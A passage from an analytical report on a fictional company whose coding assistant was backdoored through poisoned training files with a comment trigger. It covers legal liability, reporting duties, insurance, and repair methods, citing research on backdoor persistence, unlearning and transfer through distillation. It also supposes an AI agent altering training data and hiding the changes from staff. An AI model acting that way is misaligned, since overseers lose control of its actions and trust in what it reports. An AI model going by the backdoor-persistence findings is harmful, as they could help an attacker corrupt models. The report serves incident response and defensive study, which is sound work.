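The disappearing messages are weaker evidence than they may seem. Ubiquiti could treat a one-day log expiry as suspicious because an honest engineer had little reason to set it. Korbak says disappearing messages are a basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley. If he is right, an innocent employee is about as likely to use them as a guilty one. OpenAI says it had not approved Signal for this use and that the app was not the only reason for the dismissals.

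Without the evidence, outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI's findings were correct. The claim of retaliation would have been easier to test if the allegation had been in writing and someone with no part in the dispute over outside access had made the decision. Korbak says that colleagues are now afraid to talk to outside groups. OpenAI denies punishing people for raising concerns. Either way, a company that needs staff to report odd changes in a pipeline has reason to care whether they believe they will be punished for speaking up.

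California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents who report certain catastrophic dangers or breaches of the law. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates. A corrupted coding assistant would not always involve such a danger or breach, so the invented company should extend the same protection to anyone who reports suspected tampering.

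The company still has to check what employees report. Sharp posed as a whistleblower at Ubiquiti when he was himself the thief, and an employee could report a colleague out of spite. The person who receives reports should give investigators the factual claim, such as a file name or a time, and withhold the reporter's name unless they show why they need it. Investigators can then check the claim against the records without first judging the person who made it.

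## How liability depends on who caused the corruption

The hypothetical company may want to recover its losses from whoever corrupted the training pipeline, while customers who used the insecure code may want to recover theirs from the company. The cause matters a great deal to the company's claims, because it can only sue a person or firm it can identify. It matters less to the customers' claims, because they bought the assistant from the company regardless of who tampered with it.

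In most civil cases, the claimant has to show that their account is more likely than not to be true, whereas in a criminal case the prosecutor has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. The investigators' estimate of a 61% to 80% chance of an intrusion might persuade a civil court that an outsider broke in, if records supported it, but it would not establish which outsider to hold responsible.

### Computer-crime law after Van Buren

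Someone who steals a token and uses it to write files to a company's storage breaks the main US computer-crime law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. The hard part is usually arresting them. For example, US prosecutors charged six Russian officers over the Olympic Destroyer attack, but Russia's constitution forbids the extradition of its citizens.

An employee who corrupts data they have permission to handle is a harder case. The statute also covers people who exceed their authorised access. Gibson Dunn's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) quotes the definition, which is using permitted access to obtain or change information that the person "is not entitled so to obtain or alter".

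Nathan Van Buren, a Georgia police sergeant, took money to look up a licence plate in a database he was allowed to use. In June 2021 the US Supreme Court ruled, six to three, that he had not exceeded his authorised access under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). The Congressional Research Service's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) explains that a person who may obtain information for some purposes does not break this law by obtaining it for a forbidden one. Proskauer's *Supreme Court Ends Long-Running Circuit Split over CFAA "Exceeds Authorized Access" Issue* (2021) describes this as a "gates-up-or-down" test, in which a person either could enter that part of the system or could not.

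The court feared that a broader reading would make criminals of millions of people who break workplace computer rules. Under that reading, liability would also have depended on whether an employer worded its rule as a limit on access or on use. But Akin Gump's *Landmark Supreme Court Decision on Federal Anti-Hacking Law* points out that the judges did not settle what counts as a barrier to access. A password clearly counts, but a written policy may not.

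In the invented case, the company gave the shared token to four engineers, so they were authorized to access the merged data. Someone who copied the token from a settings file without permission would be easier to prosecute. If the company had forbidden the engineers to change the merged data by hand but the token still let them do it, the outcome of a prosecution would be uncertain.

Prosecutors can also use a separate part of the statute, which punishes anyone who knowingly sends a program, code or command to a computer and so intentionally causes damage without authorisation. Damage includes harm to the integrity of data. Nickolas Sharp pleaded guilty under this provision in the Ubiquiti case. In 2017 a federal appeals court upheld the conviction, under the same provision, of Michael Thomas, an IT administrator who had deleted his employer's files. He argued that his job authorised him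 to delete files, but the court held that it had not authorised him to cause that damage.

The Thomas case reduces Banerjee and Aarne's doubt about using the statute against staff who subvert a model through legitimate access. Some doubt remains because Thomas destroyed files, while a saboteur who adds 120 bad files leaves the originals intact. Banerjee and Aarne think the Economic Espionage Act clearly applies if a foreign government is involved. That law covers altering or destroying a trade secret as well as stealing one, so it could apply to an employee who changed a secret training set for a foreign government.

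These offences require intent, so an engineer who merges the wrong folder by mistake does not commit them. An AI agent cannot commit them either, because the law does not treat it as a person, but someone who deliberately uses one to cause damage could be guilty.

A victim that lost at least $5,000 within a year can also sue under the computer-crime statute, normally within two years of the act or of discovering the damage. It can claim the cost of responding, assessing the damage and restoring the data. A company that relies on a criminal court to order repayment may recover less. In *Lagos v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court decided that the main federal restitution law does not cover the cost of a private investigation the victim chose to carry out.

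### Claims against strangers, suppliers and staff

If the bad files came from a public site, the company probably has no contract with the person who posted them, and may not know who they are. A site owner could argue that they published text on their own site and the company copied it without asking. This argument is stronger if the owner had told crawlers to stay away. The company could reply that the owner meant to damage its models, which is the stated aim of the organisers of Poison Fountain. No court seems to have decided such a case.

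A supplier is usually easier to identify than an outside attacker and more able to pay. The company's claim depends on what the supplier promised. A contract might guarantee that the files match an agreed description, that the supplier has checked its workers, or that it will report a break-in within a set time. If the contract only requires the supplier to deliver 200,000 code examples, delivering insecure ones may not breach it. The company also has to prove that the files were bad when they arrived, which is easy if it kept the supplier's hashes and its own raw copy of the files.

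Many contracts limit the supplier's liability to a year's fees and exclude indirect losses. A supplier that charges $500,000 a year might owe at most that amount for a fault that cost the company millions. The company should notify a supplier as soon as it suspects a fault, because contracts often set a deadline for complaints.

Open-source software usually comes with no warranty. The common MIT licence provides software "as is" and disclaims liability for damage. If a corrupted open-source library had stolen the invented company's token, the company would probably have no claim against the library's volunteer maintainers.

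An employee who sabotages a pipeline breaches their contract and their duty of loyalty, and the employer can sue, as ByteDance has done in China. The main limit is that even a well-paid engineer could repay only a small part of a $20 million loss. Sharp's restitution, for example, was a tiny fraction of the fall in Ubiquiti's market value.

Suing an employee for an honest error rarely makes sense, though English courts have allowed it since a 1957 case in which a driver injured his father at work and the employer's insurer recovered the compensation from the driver. The decision was so unpopular that insurers agreed not to bring such claims except where there was collusion or deliberate misconduct.

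If an AI agent made the change, the company may have a claim under its contract with the agent's supplier. That claim is stronger if the agent exceeded its permissions than if the company gave it write access and vague instructions. If the company built the agent itself, it has no supplier to sue.

### When an employer answers for its staff

Under vicarious liability, employers are generally liable for harm their staff cause in the course of their work, even if the employer took every reasonable precaution. This clearly covers an engineer who breaks a filter while trying to improve it, but it may not cover sabotage.

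The leading British case concerns the supermarket chain Morrisons. Andrew Skelton, a senior auditor there, resented a disciplinary warning. In late 2013 the company gave him payroll data to pass to its outside auditors, and he secretly kept a copy. In January 2014 he published the details of nearly 100,000 employees online. He had set up the email account involved using a colleague's personal details, to try to frame the colleague. A court sentenced Skelton to eight years in prison, and more than 9,000 current and former employees sued Morrisons.

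Two courts held Morrisons liable, but in April 2020 the UK Supreme Court unanimously reversed them. Skelton's job had given him the opportunity to publish the data, but the court found that he did so in pursuit of a personal vendetta, and that this was not closely enough connected with the task Morrisons had given him. The court also said that data-protection law does not rule out vicarious liability in other cases.

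Most US states apply a similar principle. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of the law, treats independent conduct as outside the scope of employment if the employee did not intend it to serve any purpose of the employer. California's courts can also hold an employer liable if the act was a foreseeable outgrowth of the job. Sabotage motivated by a grudge about how a company shares out its chips could meet that test.

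An engineer's motive can affect whether customers have a claim. If an engineer skipped a data filter to meet a deadline, the company would usually be liable because the engineer was acting on its behalf. If the engineer added corrupted files out of revenge, the company could argue that it was a victim too.

### Negligence, contracts and blaming the AI

A company that is not vicariously liable for a saboteur may still have been negligent. Customers would ask why four engineers and an agent shared one token, and why the merge job accepted files without checking their hashes. Both weaknesses would have helped an intruder as much as an employee. A third party's crime does not automatically excuse the company either. Under US law, the company can still be liable if its behaviour was careless because of the risk of such a crime.

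Published guidance can make negligence easier to prove. The 2025 guidance from the NSA and its partner agencies is voluntary, but a customer's lawyer could cite its advice on hashes and signed revisions as evidence of what a careful company does. The company could reply that few of its competitors use them. US courts treat common practice as evidence of reasonable care, but not as a complete defence.

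Many US states do not allow a business customer to sue for negligence over purely financial loss when it has a contract with the seller, so the customer has to rely on the contract. Software contracts usually cap the seller's liability, though some caps don't apply to gross negligence or deliberate wrongdoing. A customer would therefore gain more from showing that managers knew about the shared token and ignored it than from identifying who used it at 03:10.

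In California, the company can't defend itself against these claims by arguing that its AI agent caused the harm autonomously. Since January 2026, state law has barred that defence for anyone who developed, modified or used the AI system. The company can still dispute that the agent made the change, or that the change caused the customer's loss.

An employee may also have a defamation claim if the company publicly accuses them of sabotage. In England, a company that argues in its defence that the accusation was true has to prove it. In the US, an employee who sues over a statement on a matter of public concern usually has to prove it was false. The company could lose an English case even if the employee was guilty, unless it has evidence that identifies one person.

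### The EU's new product liability rules

An individual harmed by software usually cannot prove what went wrong inside it. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) reduces that problem by making manufacturers liable without proof of fault. Software, including AI systems that users reach through the cloud, counts as a product. Software is defective if it does not provide the safety the public is entitled to expect, and a security weakness can make it defective.

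The directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Member states must write it into national law by the same date, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. Earlier products stay under a 1985 directive, which left it unclear whether software was a product. But a software update that substantially modifies a product counts as a new release. If the company retrains the assistant and releases it after 9 December, the new rules may apply even if it first sold the assistant before then.

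The directive does not cover many of the invented company's customers, because only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damaged property, or lost or corrupted data. It excludes property used only for work, and any data used for work, even if the owner also uses that data privately. If someone uses the assistant to write a program for storing family photographs, and a hacker exploits the insecure code to delete them, the user may have a claim. A bank with the same flaw in its payment system cannot claim under the directive, but it can still use contract law and other national laws.

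The cause of the corruption makes little difference to people who can claim. The company's liability as manufacturer does not fall because a third party also contributed to the damage, and the European Parliament and Council give the example of someone exploiting a security weakness. The company cannot limit its liability to injured people by contract, and national law cannot cap it. A court can reduce the payment if the injured person was at fault, for example by ignoring an update that would have fixed the problem.

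If a claimant presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, including new documents it has to compile from its records. Judges must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and they can protect trade secrets. In the invented case, a claimant might ask for the results of the 500-task test and a summary of how the 120 files entered the training set.

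Courts also have to presume that the product was defective in some circumstances, unless the manufacturer proves otherwise:

- The manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence that the court ordered.
- The product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage.
- The product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
- The claimant would find the defect excessively difficult to prove, for technical or scientific reasons, and shows that it is likely.

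The last of these suits machine learning because a claimant can show that proof would be excessively difficult without explaining how the AI system works. The court can likewise presume that the defect caused the damage.

A manufacturer can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available at the time. A company whose model had learned from poison like Phantom Transfer, which no tested filter could reliably catch, might try this defence. It would be harder for the invented company because its engineers confirmed the fault with a simple test, although they knew which comment to try. Member states can also withdraw the defence for particular products. Software manufacturers cannot avoid liability by showing that the defect appeared after release if they still controlled the software or its updates.

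If a supplier's defective software caused the damage, the injured person can claim the full amount from either the supplier or the company that built the software into its product, and whichever pays can then pursue the other under national law. However, customers of small software firms can agree in advance not to pursue them. If the bad component was free open-source software supplied outside any business, only the company that built it into its product is liable. The directive is less clear about whether a dataset counts as a component. Its definition includes intangible items, but its introduction says that information, including "the mere source code of software", is not a product.

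### Who can pursue whom

The table lists the company's claims and the claims against it, mainly under US law. In the EU, an individual who suffers one of the covered kinds of damage can claim compensation from the company whichever explanation for the corruption is correct.

| Explanation | Is there a crime? | Whom the company can sue | What customers can argue against the company |
|---|---|---|---|
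| Poisoned public data | Untested | Whoever posted it, if it can find them | It filtered its data carelessly |
| Intrusion | Yes | The intruder, who is rarely within reach | Its security was poor |
| Supplier's fault or compromise | Only if someone tampered deliberately | The supplier, usually up to a cap | It did not check what it bought |
| Insider sabotage | Probably, though untested for models | The employee, who can rarely pay much | It supervised staff badly; in some places, it is liable as their employer |
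| Internal error | Usually not | In practice, nobody | It is liable for mistakes its staff make at work |
| Action by an AI agent | Only if a person meant harm | Perhaps the agent's supplier | It gave the agent too much access |

### Which reporting duties depend on the cause

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2023) requires public companies to report material cybersecurity incidents, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important. Its definition of an incident covers "unauthorized" events, and the SEC said when it adopted the rule that accidental events are generally unauthorised too, "even if there is no confirmed malicious activity". A broken filter could therefore be reportable. A design that a company chose and later regretted, such as OpenAI's use of thumbs-up votes in training, probably would not be, because the company had authorised it.

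A company must file its report within four business days of deciding that an incident is material, even if it doesn't yet know who was responsible. It has to state which required details it doesn't yet know, and add them within four business days of learning them. The rule also covers systems that the company uses but doesn't own, so an incident at a cloud provider or data supplier can qualify. The US Attorney General can delay publication if publishing the report would endanger national security or public safety.

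The rule may not last. American Banker's *Banks fight to scrap an SEC cyberattack rule* reported in June 2026 that five banking groups had asked the SEC to repeal it and that the commission was reviewing its disclosure rules. The banks argue that public reports help attackers find vulnerable companies. Criminals have also used the rule in ransom negotiations, and one gang reported its victim to the SEC. Supporters reply that filings contain no technical details that attackers could use. In the two years after the SEC clarified the rule in 2024, 29 companies reported material incidents and 50 voluntarily reported other incidents. In *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026), A&O Shearman expects some of the commission's wider disclosure reforms to become final in early 2027.

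California's rules depend more on the cause. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. They have to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. Four kinds of incident qualify:

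- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them without permission, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk causes harm. Such a risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, through specified routes such as an unsupervised cyberattack by a model.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

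An assistant that writes insecure code would not usually meet any of these definitions. But the last definition could apply if the company's AI agent had hidden its changes to the training data from staff, even if nobody had been hurt. An engineer who hid the same changes would not trigger that duty. The law also bars developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

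New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It also covers developers of the most advanced models, but gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident after determining that one has occurred. A company working in both states should therefore plan around New York's shorter deadline.

The EU's AI Act places its most detailed duties about poisoning on providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used to select job applicants. Providers must take appropriate measures against attempts to manipulate training data. The systems must record events automatically while they operate, and providers must keep any logs they control for at least six months. These logs would help show what the system did, but not who changed its training data. Providers must report serious incidents within 15 days, or sooner if someone has died or critical infrastructure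 has failed. The EU agreed in 2026 to postpone these duties to December 2027 for most uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

A coding assistant is not usually high-risk, but the developer of the general-purpose model behind it may have other duties. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk". Its developer has to protect it against cyberattacks and report serious incidents without undue delay. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. An incident is serious if it leads to certain harms, including death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure, whether the cause was an attack, sabotage or a mistake.

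The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital elements, and some of its reporting duties depend on whether there was an attacker. Since September 2026, manufacturers have had to give an early warning within 24 hours of learning that a malicious actor is exploiting a weakness in their product. They also have to report severe security incidents. If the assistant comes with software that customers install, the company should check whether the law applies.

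| Reporting duty | Does the cause matter? | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US securities rule | An accident can count, but the event must be unauthorised | Four business days after deciding that it is material | In force in June 2026; industry groups want repeal |
| California SB 53 | For some kinds of incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | For some kinds of incident | 72 hours | Due in January 2027 |
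| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | No | Without undue delay | In force since August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | No | 15 days at most | Due from December 2027 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | For the duty to report exploited weaknesses | 24 hours for the first warning | In force since September 2026 |

### Insurance and the meaning of "war"

Companies can insure against some of these losses, but they often need different policies for different causes. Cyber policies usually cover break-ins. Many also cover damage by a rogue employee, but exclude sabotage by senior executives. Crime policies cover losses from dishonest staff, but often only stolen money or property, so they may not pay for a spoiled training run. Professional liability policies can cover customers' claims that a product failed. Cover for an honest error that damages the company's own systems is often an optional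 extra with a lower limit.

Insurance may not cover an attack by a state, because many policies exclude acts of war. In June 2017 malicious software called NotPetya spread around the world from a corrupted update to Ukrainian accounting software. It damaged about 40,000 computers at the drug company Merck, which put its losses at $1.4 billion. The US and British governments blamed the Russian military. Merck's insurers refused to pay, citing an exclusion for "hostile or warlike action".

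A New Jersey court ruled for Merck in December 2021, and an appeals court agreed in May 2023. The judges found that the exclusion applied to military action and did not cover an attack on the computers of a company that supplied no army, even if a state was behind it. They therefore did not have to decide whether Russia was responsible. Merck settled with the remaining insurers in January 2024, before the state's highest court could hear the case.

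Since March 2023, the insurance market Lloyd's of London has required its cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function or its security. The policies must also include a method for deciding whether a state was responsible. One set of template clauses relies first on attribution by the government of the country where the computers are. Until that government attributes the attack, the insurer can rely on a reasonable inference about who was responsible and withhold payment. A company that announces on weak evidence that a foreign state poisoned its model could delay its claim, or lose it if the attack was severe enough.

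Some insurers now exclude harm caused by AI. In January 2026, a widely used supplier of standard American policy wording introduced optional exclusions for injury and damage arising from generative AI. Under a broad enough exclusion, the invented company would receive no insurance payout for harm its assistant caused, whether an intruder, an employee or no one was to blame.

### The bill in the invented case

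Suppose the investigation and repairs cost the company $6 million and its customers lose $40 million. Their contracts cap what they can recover from the company at $14 million, so its total bill is $20 million. The company's cyber policy pays up to $15 million if an outsider was responsible, and nothing if an employee or contractor was. A convicted saboteur could repay $1 million. These figures are invented.

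| | Intrusion proved | Sabotage proved | Cause unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's bill before recoveries | $20 million | $20 million | $20 million |
| Paid by the insurer | $15 million | Nothing | Nothing or $15 million |
| Repaid by the culprit | Nothing | $1 million | Nothing |
| Left for the company | $5 million | $19 million | $20 million or $5 million |

If the cause stays unknown, the outcome depends on who has to prove it. A policyholder generally has to show that a loss falls within the cover, while the insurer has to show that an exclusion applies. Suppose the evidence suggests a 48% chance of intrusion and a 47% chance of sabotage. If the policy covers only "acts of outsiders", the company has to prove an intrusion and can't. If the policy covers all corruption except "acts of employees", the insurer has to prove sabotage and can't do so on the same evidence, so it pays $15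 million.

The calculation shows how much money can depend on one test, although courts do not decide cases from a table of probabilities and would want evidence for each number. Before anyone checks the engineers' laptops, the probability of intrusion is 61%, and the company would probably win its claim under either wording. If the check found no malware, the probability of sabotage would rise to about 66%, and the company would probably get nothing. The company therefore has a financial reason not to check. But most policies require the holder to cooperate and be truthful, and a company that hid the result could lose its cover altogether.

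Whatever caused the corruption, the customers bear the other $26 million of their losses unless they can overcome the liability caps in their contracts. That would usually require evidence of gross negligence or deliberate wrongdoing by the company. Proof that an outsider or a junior employee added the files would not be enough.

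## Repairing the model and the pipeline

The invented company can repair its assistant without knowing who corrupted it, because the 120 bad files do the same damage whoever added them. Keeping the next training run clean is harder, because the weakness the company needs to fix depends on what caused the corruption.

### Repairs that need no culprit

The company can start some repairs as soon as the evidence is safe, beginning by rolling back to the previous release. If some customers can't switch back at once, it can block prompts that contain the trigger comment, although this catches only the wordings that engineers know about. It then removes the traced files from the training data, returns to a copy of the model from before the corruption, and trains again.

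The company should finish that last step only after it has closed the way in, and how it does so depends on the cause.

| Explanation | Remedy | What goes wrong under another diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned public data | Drop or refilter the source, and warn others who collect from it | The company blames an intruder and changes passwords, and the next download fetches the same pages |
| Intrusion | Rebuild the breached machines and replace every credential stored on them | The company dismisses an engineer, stops looking, and leaves the intruder inside |
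| Supplier's fault or compromise | Stop deliveries, check earlier ones, and change supplier if necessary | The company repairs its own filter, and the next delivery carries a flaw that the filter does not catch |
| Insider sabotage | Remove the person's access and review their other changes | The company changes all the passwords and gives the saboteur a new one |
| Internal error | Fix the faulty step and add a test for it | The company removes the engineer who ran the script, and the script repeats the error for the next engineer |
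| Action by an AI agent | Narrow the agent's permissions and correct its instructions | The company replaces the "stolen" token and hands the new one to the same agent |

After an intrusion, the company has to rebuild infected laptops before it issues new credentials, because malware that copied an engineer's old token will copy the new one too. After sabotage, closing the saboteur's account may not be enough. Someone with pipeline access could have created other tokens or scheduled a job to run months later, so engineers should list everything that person set up.

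### Does it matter whether the culprit was an insider?

Tirado, in *Data Poisoning*, an article for the security company ReliaQuest, calls the division between supply-chain attacks and insider threats a "false distinction". He argues that how someone got into a system may matter less than what they could reach, so a company should start by finding out who can influence its pipeline. ReliaQuest sells a product that tracks this kind of activity, but the argument doesn't depend on it.

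On the first day of a response, the repair work is largely the same for an outside attack and an internal failure. Whoever used the shared token at 03:10 could write to the same files, so engineers have to check those files and revoke the token in either case.

The argument fails once the company gives people new logins. By the earlier figures, the chance of sabotage was 20% to 38% before anyone checked the laptops. If the company only replaces the token, there is roughly the same chance that the culprit is an insider, who may still have valid access. An insider may also read the repair plan in a team chat, which an intruder could do only by breaking into the chat as well.

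The company can choose controls that work against both outside attacks and internal failures. It can make the merge job reject any file missing from the labelling stage's hash list, and require two people to approve any change to that job or its inputs. Neither an intruder with one stolen login nor an engineer acting alone could get past these controls. They would also stop many honest mistakes and unwanted changes by the coding agent. Two colluding employees, or an intruder who controlled two accounts, could still defeat them.

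Tirado also writes that no real playbook yet exists for responding to a poisoned AI system. Companies therefore have to put together a repair plan from research on removing backdoors, and most of those studies test one model and one kind of attack at a time.

### Removing the files and training again

The most relevant evidence comes from tests of CodeTracer. Gao and colleagues cut the attacks' success rate to 3% or less by removing the files that CodeTracer had flagged, but the rate stayed high when they removed the files that other tracing methods had flagged.

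During a repair, engineers can tolerate more wrongly flagged files than would be acceptable in an accusation. In the invented case, they can delete all 300 flagged files, including the 180 that reviewers cleared, because losing them will barely affect the training set. They should keep copies of the deleted files as evidence.

Missing some of the corrupted files is the greater danger. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) explains that retraining can fail after poisoning because unidentified bad examples put the trigger back into the new model. According to *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026), existing methods for removing the effects of bad data get rapidly worse when engineers have identified less than 80% of it.

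The invented company has found about 97% of the bad files and missed perhaps four. That is well above 80%, but the number missed may matter more than the percentage. If an attacker had planted 1,000 files, finding 97% would leave 30, and 20 were enough for most of the attacks in the CodeTracer tests.

Because the bad files first appeared at the merge step, the company can run the merge again using only files that match the approved outputs of earlier stages. This is better than deleting files one by one because it also removes bad files that the tool missed, provided they entered in the same way. The engineers can then compare the old merged set with the new one. If the tool flagged 120 files and the two sets differ by 124, it probably missed four. If they differ by 5,000, the corruption was much larger than anyone thought.

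### Where to restart the training

The company saved 32 checkpoints during post-training, so it may want to restart from the last one that behaved well. If the assistant passes the trigger test at checkpoint 11 and fails it at checkpoint 12, restarting from checkpoint 11 would avoid repeating about a third of the run.

However, checkpoint 11 is probably not clean. If the company shuffled the 120 files evenly through the data, the model had already trained on about 41 of them by then. A model starts writing insecure code only after it has trained on enough bad examples, so this one may need only a few more, and the new data may still contain some.

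Even the first checkpoint is suspect. Each file had a 31 in 32 chance of coming after it, so:

chance that all 120 files came after the first checkpoint = (31 ÷ 32)^120 ≈ 2%

The chance that the model was trained on at least one bad file before the first checkpoint is therefore about 98%, and the expected number is nearly four. Four files might do no harm, but restarting from that checkpoint saves only 3% of the run, which is not worth the risk. The safe choice is to restart post-training from the pretrained model. Engineers should first check that model's hash and run the trigger test on it.

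This is affordable because post-training is usually small. If the 2,000,000 examples average 1,000 tokens each, the whole set contains 2 billion tokens, about one three-thousandth of the number used to pretrain Olmo 3. If the pretrained model itself reacted to the comment, the company could, by the same reasoning, have to restart pretraining, which cost thousands of times as much.

A log of the order in which the model read its data would give the actual position of the first known bad file, replacing this estimate. For a well-shuffled run, the answer would probably be the same, since the earliest of 120 bad files would come on average after about 16,500 examples, long before the first checkpoint at 62,500. The log is more useful if the run read one source after another. If the model read the first known bad file after 1,400,000 examples, for instance, the company could restart from checkpoint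 22, saved at 1,375,000, and save more than two thirds of the work.

The log gives positions only for the files that the engineers know about. If four missed files were scattered at random, there would be about a 99% chance that at least one came before checkpoint 22. The engineers should therefore use a late checkpoint only after comparing the whole merged set with its approved inputs.

### Training the behaviour away

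A company may want to avoid retraining, for instance because it bought the model and has no copy of the original data. The simplest alternative is to continue training on clean examples and hope that this removes the behaviour.

Retraining on clean data often works in part. Souly and colleagues found that a backdoor planted early in fine-tuning faded almost to nothing after about 100,000 clean examples. In pretraining, clean data weakened a backdoor much more slowly. Retraining on safe data has had similarly mixed results against backdoors that bypass a model's safeguards. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes tests in which backdoors with short triggers nearly stopped working after one round of retraining, while those with longer triggers survived several.

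The closest test to the invented case used coding agents with a backdoor triggered by a comment. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, gave backdoored models clean training of the kind a developer would do anyway. The attack's success rate fell from 100% to 20% in a model with 7 billion weights and to 7% in one with 30 billion. Reinforcement learning on real programming tasks then left those rates almost unchanged, at 20% and 8%. The bad behaviour never appeared in 100 test prompts without the trigger, so the model would have looked healthy to a developer who didn't know about the comment. The researchers also found that an attacker can prepare a backdoor to survive this training much better.

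If the engineers don't know a backdoor's trigger, they can plant a harmless backdoor of their own and then train the model out of it, hoping that the unknown one disappears too. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) reports 115 experiments with this method on a model with 8 billion weights. Planting the harmless backdoor erased about 56% of the original backdoors, and training it away removed almost all the rest. Sometimes, planting it instead made the old trigger set off the new behaviour.

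The invented company knows one trigger but can't rule out others. Huang and colleagues tested this situation by planting up to four backdoors in a model, then training away one whose trigger they knew. This also removed 52 of 60 others, or 87%, but a company could not tell from the outside whether its model still had a backdoor like the eight that survived. Even after successful repairs, the researchers found traces inside the model suggesting that it still recognised the old trigger, although it no longer acted on it.

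### Unlearning and patching

Unlearning methods try to remove the influence of particular training examples without fully retraining the model. Researchers developed many of them to delete private or copyrighted text, where success can mean that the model no longer repeats it. Poisoned data is harder to unlearn because the problem is a behaviour the model learned from it. According to *Position* (2026), a paper on how researchers use the word "unlearning", the model should end up as if it had never seen the bad examples, with the behaviour gone too.

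Existing unlearning methods mostly fail that test. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, 2025) concludes that they are not yet ready for practical use and offer little advantage over retraining. *SoK* (2025), a review of unlearning in language models, reports that the methods often suppress knowledge without erasing it, and that the knowledge can return after further training on harmless data. A company that unlearned the insecure code and then trained its next release from the same weights could therefore bring the problem back without any new attack.

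Patching aims at the link between the trigger and the bad behaviour, and does not need the training data. Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Patcher*, present a tool by members of the group behind CodeTracer that starts from one reported failure:

1. The tool measures how strongly each token in the reported prompt affected the bad answer, and treats the most influential ones as the suspected trigger.
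2. It puts that trigger into a small set of harmful requests and trains the model to refuse them, with and without the trigger.
3. During this training, it penalises changes to the model's answers to harmless requests, so that the rest of its behaviour stays much the same.

The researchers tested Patcher on backdoors that make a model obey harmful requests. In a Llama model with 8 billion weights, the attacks succeeded 91% to 99% of the time before the repair and at most 5% afterwards. Accuracy on ordinary tasks fell by no more than five percentage points. Plain fine-tuning left the attacks' success rate between 78% and 99%, and most of the unlearning and editing methods they tried also failed. Fine-tuning looked much better in the tests by Zhan and colleagues, who trained for far longer on thousands of clean examples. The Patcher researchers say that fine-tuning tends to fix the one reported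 case and leave the trigger working elsewhere.

Patcher has not been shown to repair insecure code. A refusal is the same short answer every time, whereas secure code differs for every task, so the invented company would need correct solutions to train on. The company already knows which comment is the trigger, so it could write such solutions for some of its 500 test tasks and test the patched model on the others. But fixing the model's response to one comment would give little evidence about its response to any other trigger.

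For the invented company, retraining on a rebuilt dataset is the best choice because it is cheap and does not depend on finding every trigger in the model. Patching makes more sense if the original data is lost or the backdoor came from pretraining. It could also protect customers who cannot move to the old release during retraining.

Whichever method the engineers choose, they should repeat the 500 tasks with the comment. A repair that left the behaviour working 3% of the time would produce about 15 insecure outputs, compared with 2 from the previous release, a large enough difference to notice. The engineers should also test reworded comments, and run the same test on every later release in case suppressed behaviour returns.

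### Models trained on the assistant's output

The faulty assistant may already have affected other models. Any model that started from its weights, such as a version adapted for one customer, may have inherited the backdoor and needs the same repair. Other models may have been trained on the assistant's output, a process called distillation.

The risk depends on what the student model was trained on. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) trained teachers to refuse any request that contained a trigger. Students that learned only from the teachers' written answers refused about 1% of requests with the trigger. Other students learned from the teachers' full output probabilities, which give the likelihood of every possible next token. When these students trained on ordinary written tasks, they refused between 19% and 85.5% of requests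 with the trigger, though none of their training examples demonstrated the backdoor. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) also reports that some backdoors can pass to students that train on clean datasets. A company that uses output probabilities to make a smaller, cheaper version of its assistant should therefore test that version first.

Written answers can carry other hidden traits. Mansurov and colleagues trained a teacher model on questions from a science test and had it answer unrelated questions. A small student model trained on those answers scored five percentage points higher on the test, while one trained on a clean teacher's answers did not improve.

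The finding that backdoors barely pass through text may also not apply to the invented company. The students' training text did not show the teacher reacting to its trigger, but the coding assistant's text might. Suppose the assistant wrote 400,000 examples for the company's next model, and one request in 2,000 contained the comment. At a rate of 86%, about 172 of the 200 answers to those requests would be insecure. The next model's training data would then contain more bad files than the original attack, all produced by the company's own system. These figures are invented, but engineers can easily search for the comment in everything the assistant wrote, including any customer conversations that the company uses for training.

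If the assistant graded other models' answers, the company should have a different model regrade them. It should also review code that its engineers wrote with the assistant, especially the pipeline code.

### What users need to know

In the fictional attack that Banerjee and Aarne describe, the company discovers after nine months that its coding agent was compromised. Nobody can tell safe code from poisoned code, so governments and businesses end up rewriting years of software. The invented company can give its customers a narrower warning because it knows the trigger. Whatever the law requires it to report, the customers need to know:

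- which release was faulty and between which dates they could have used it
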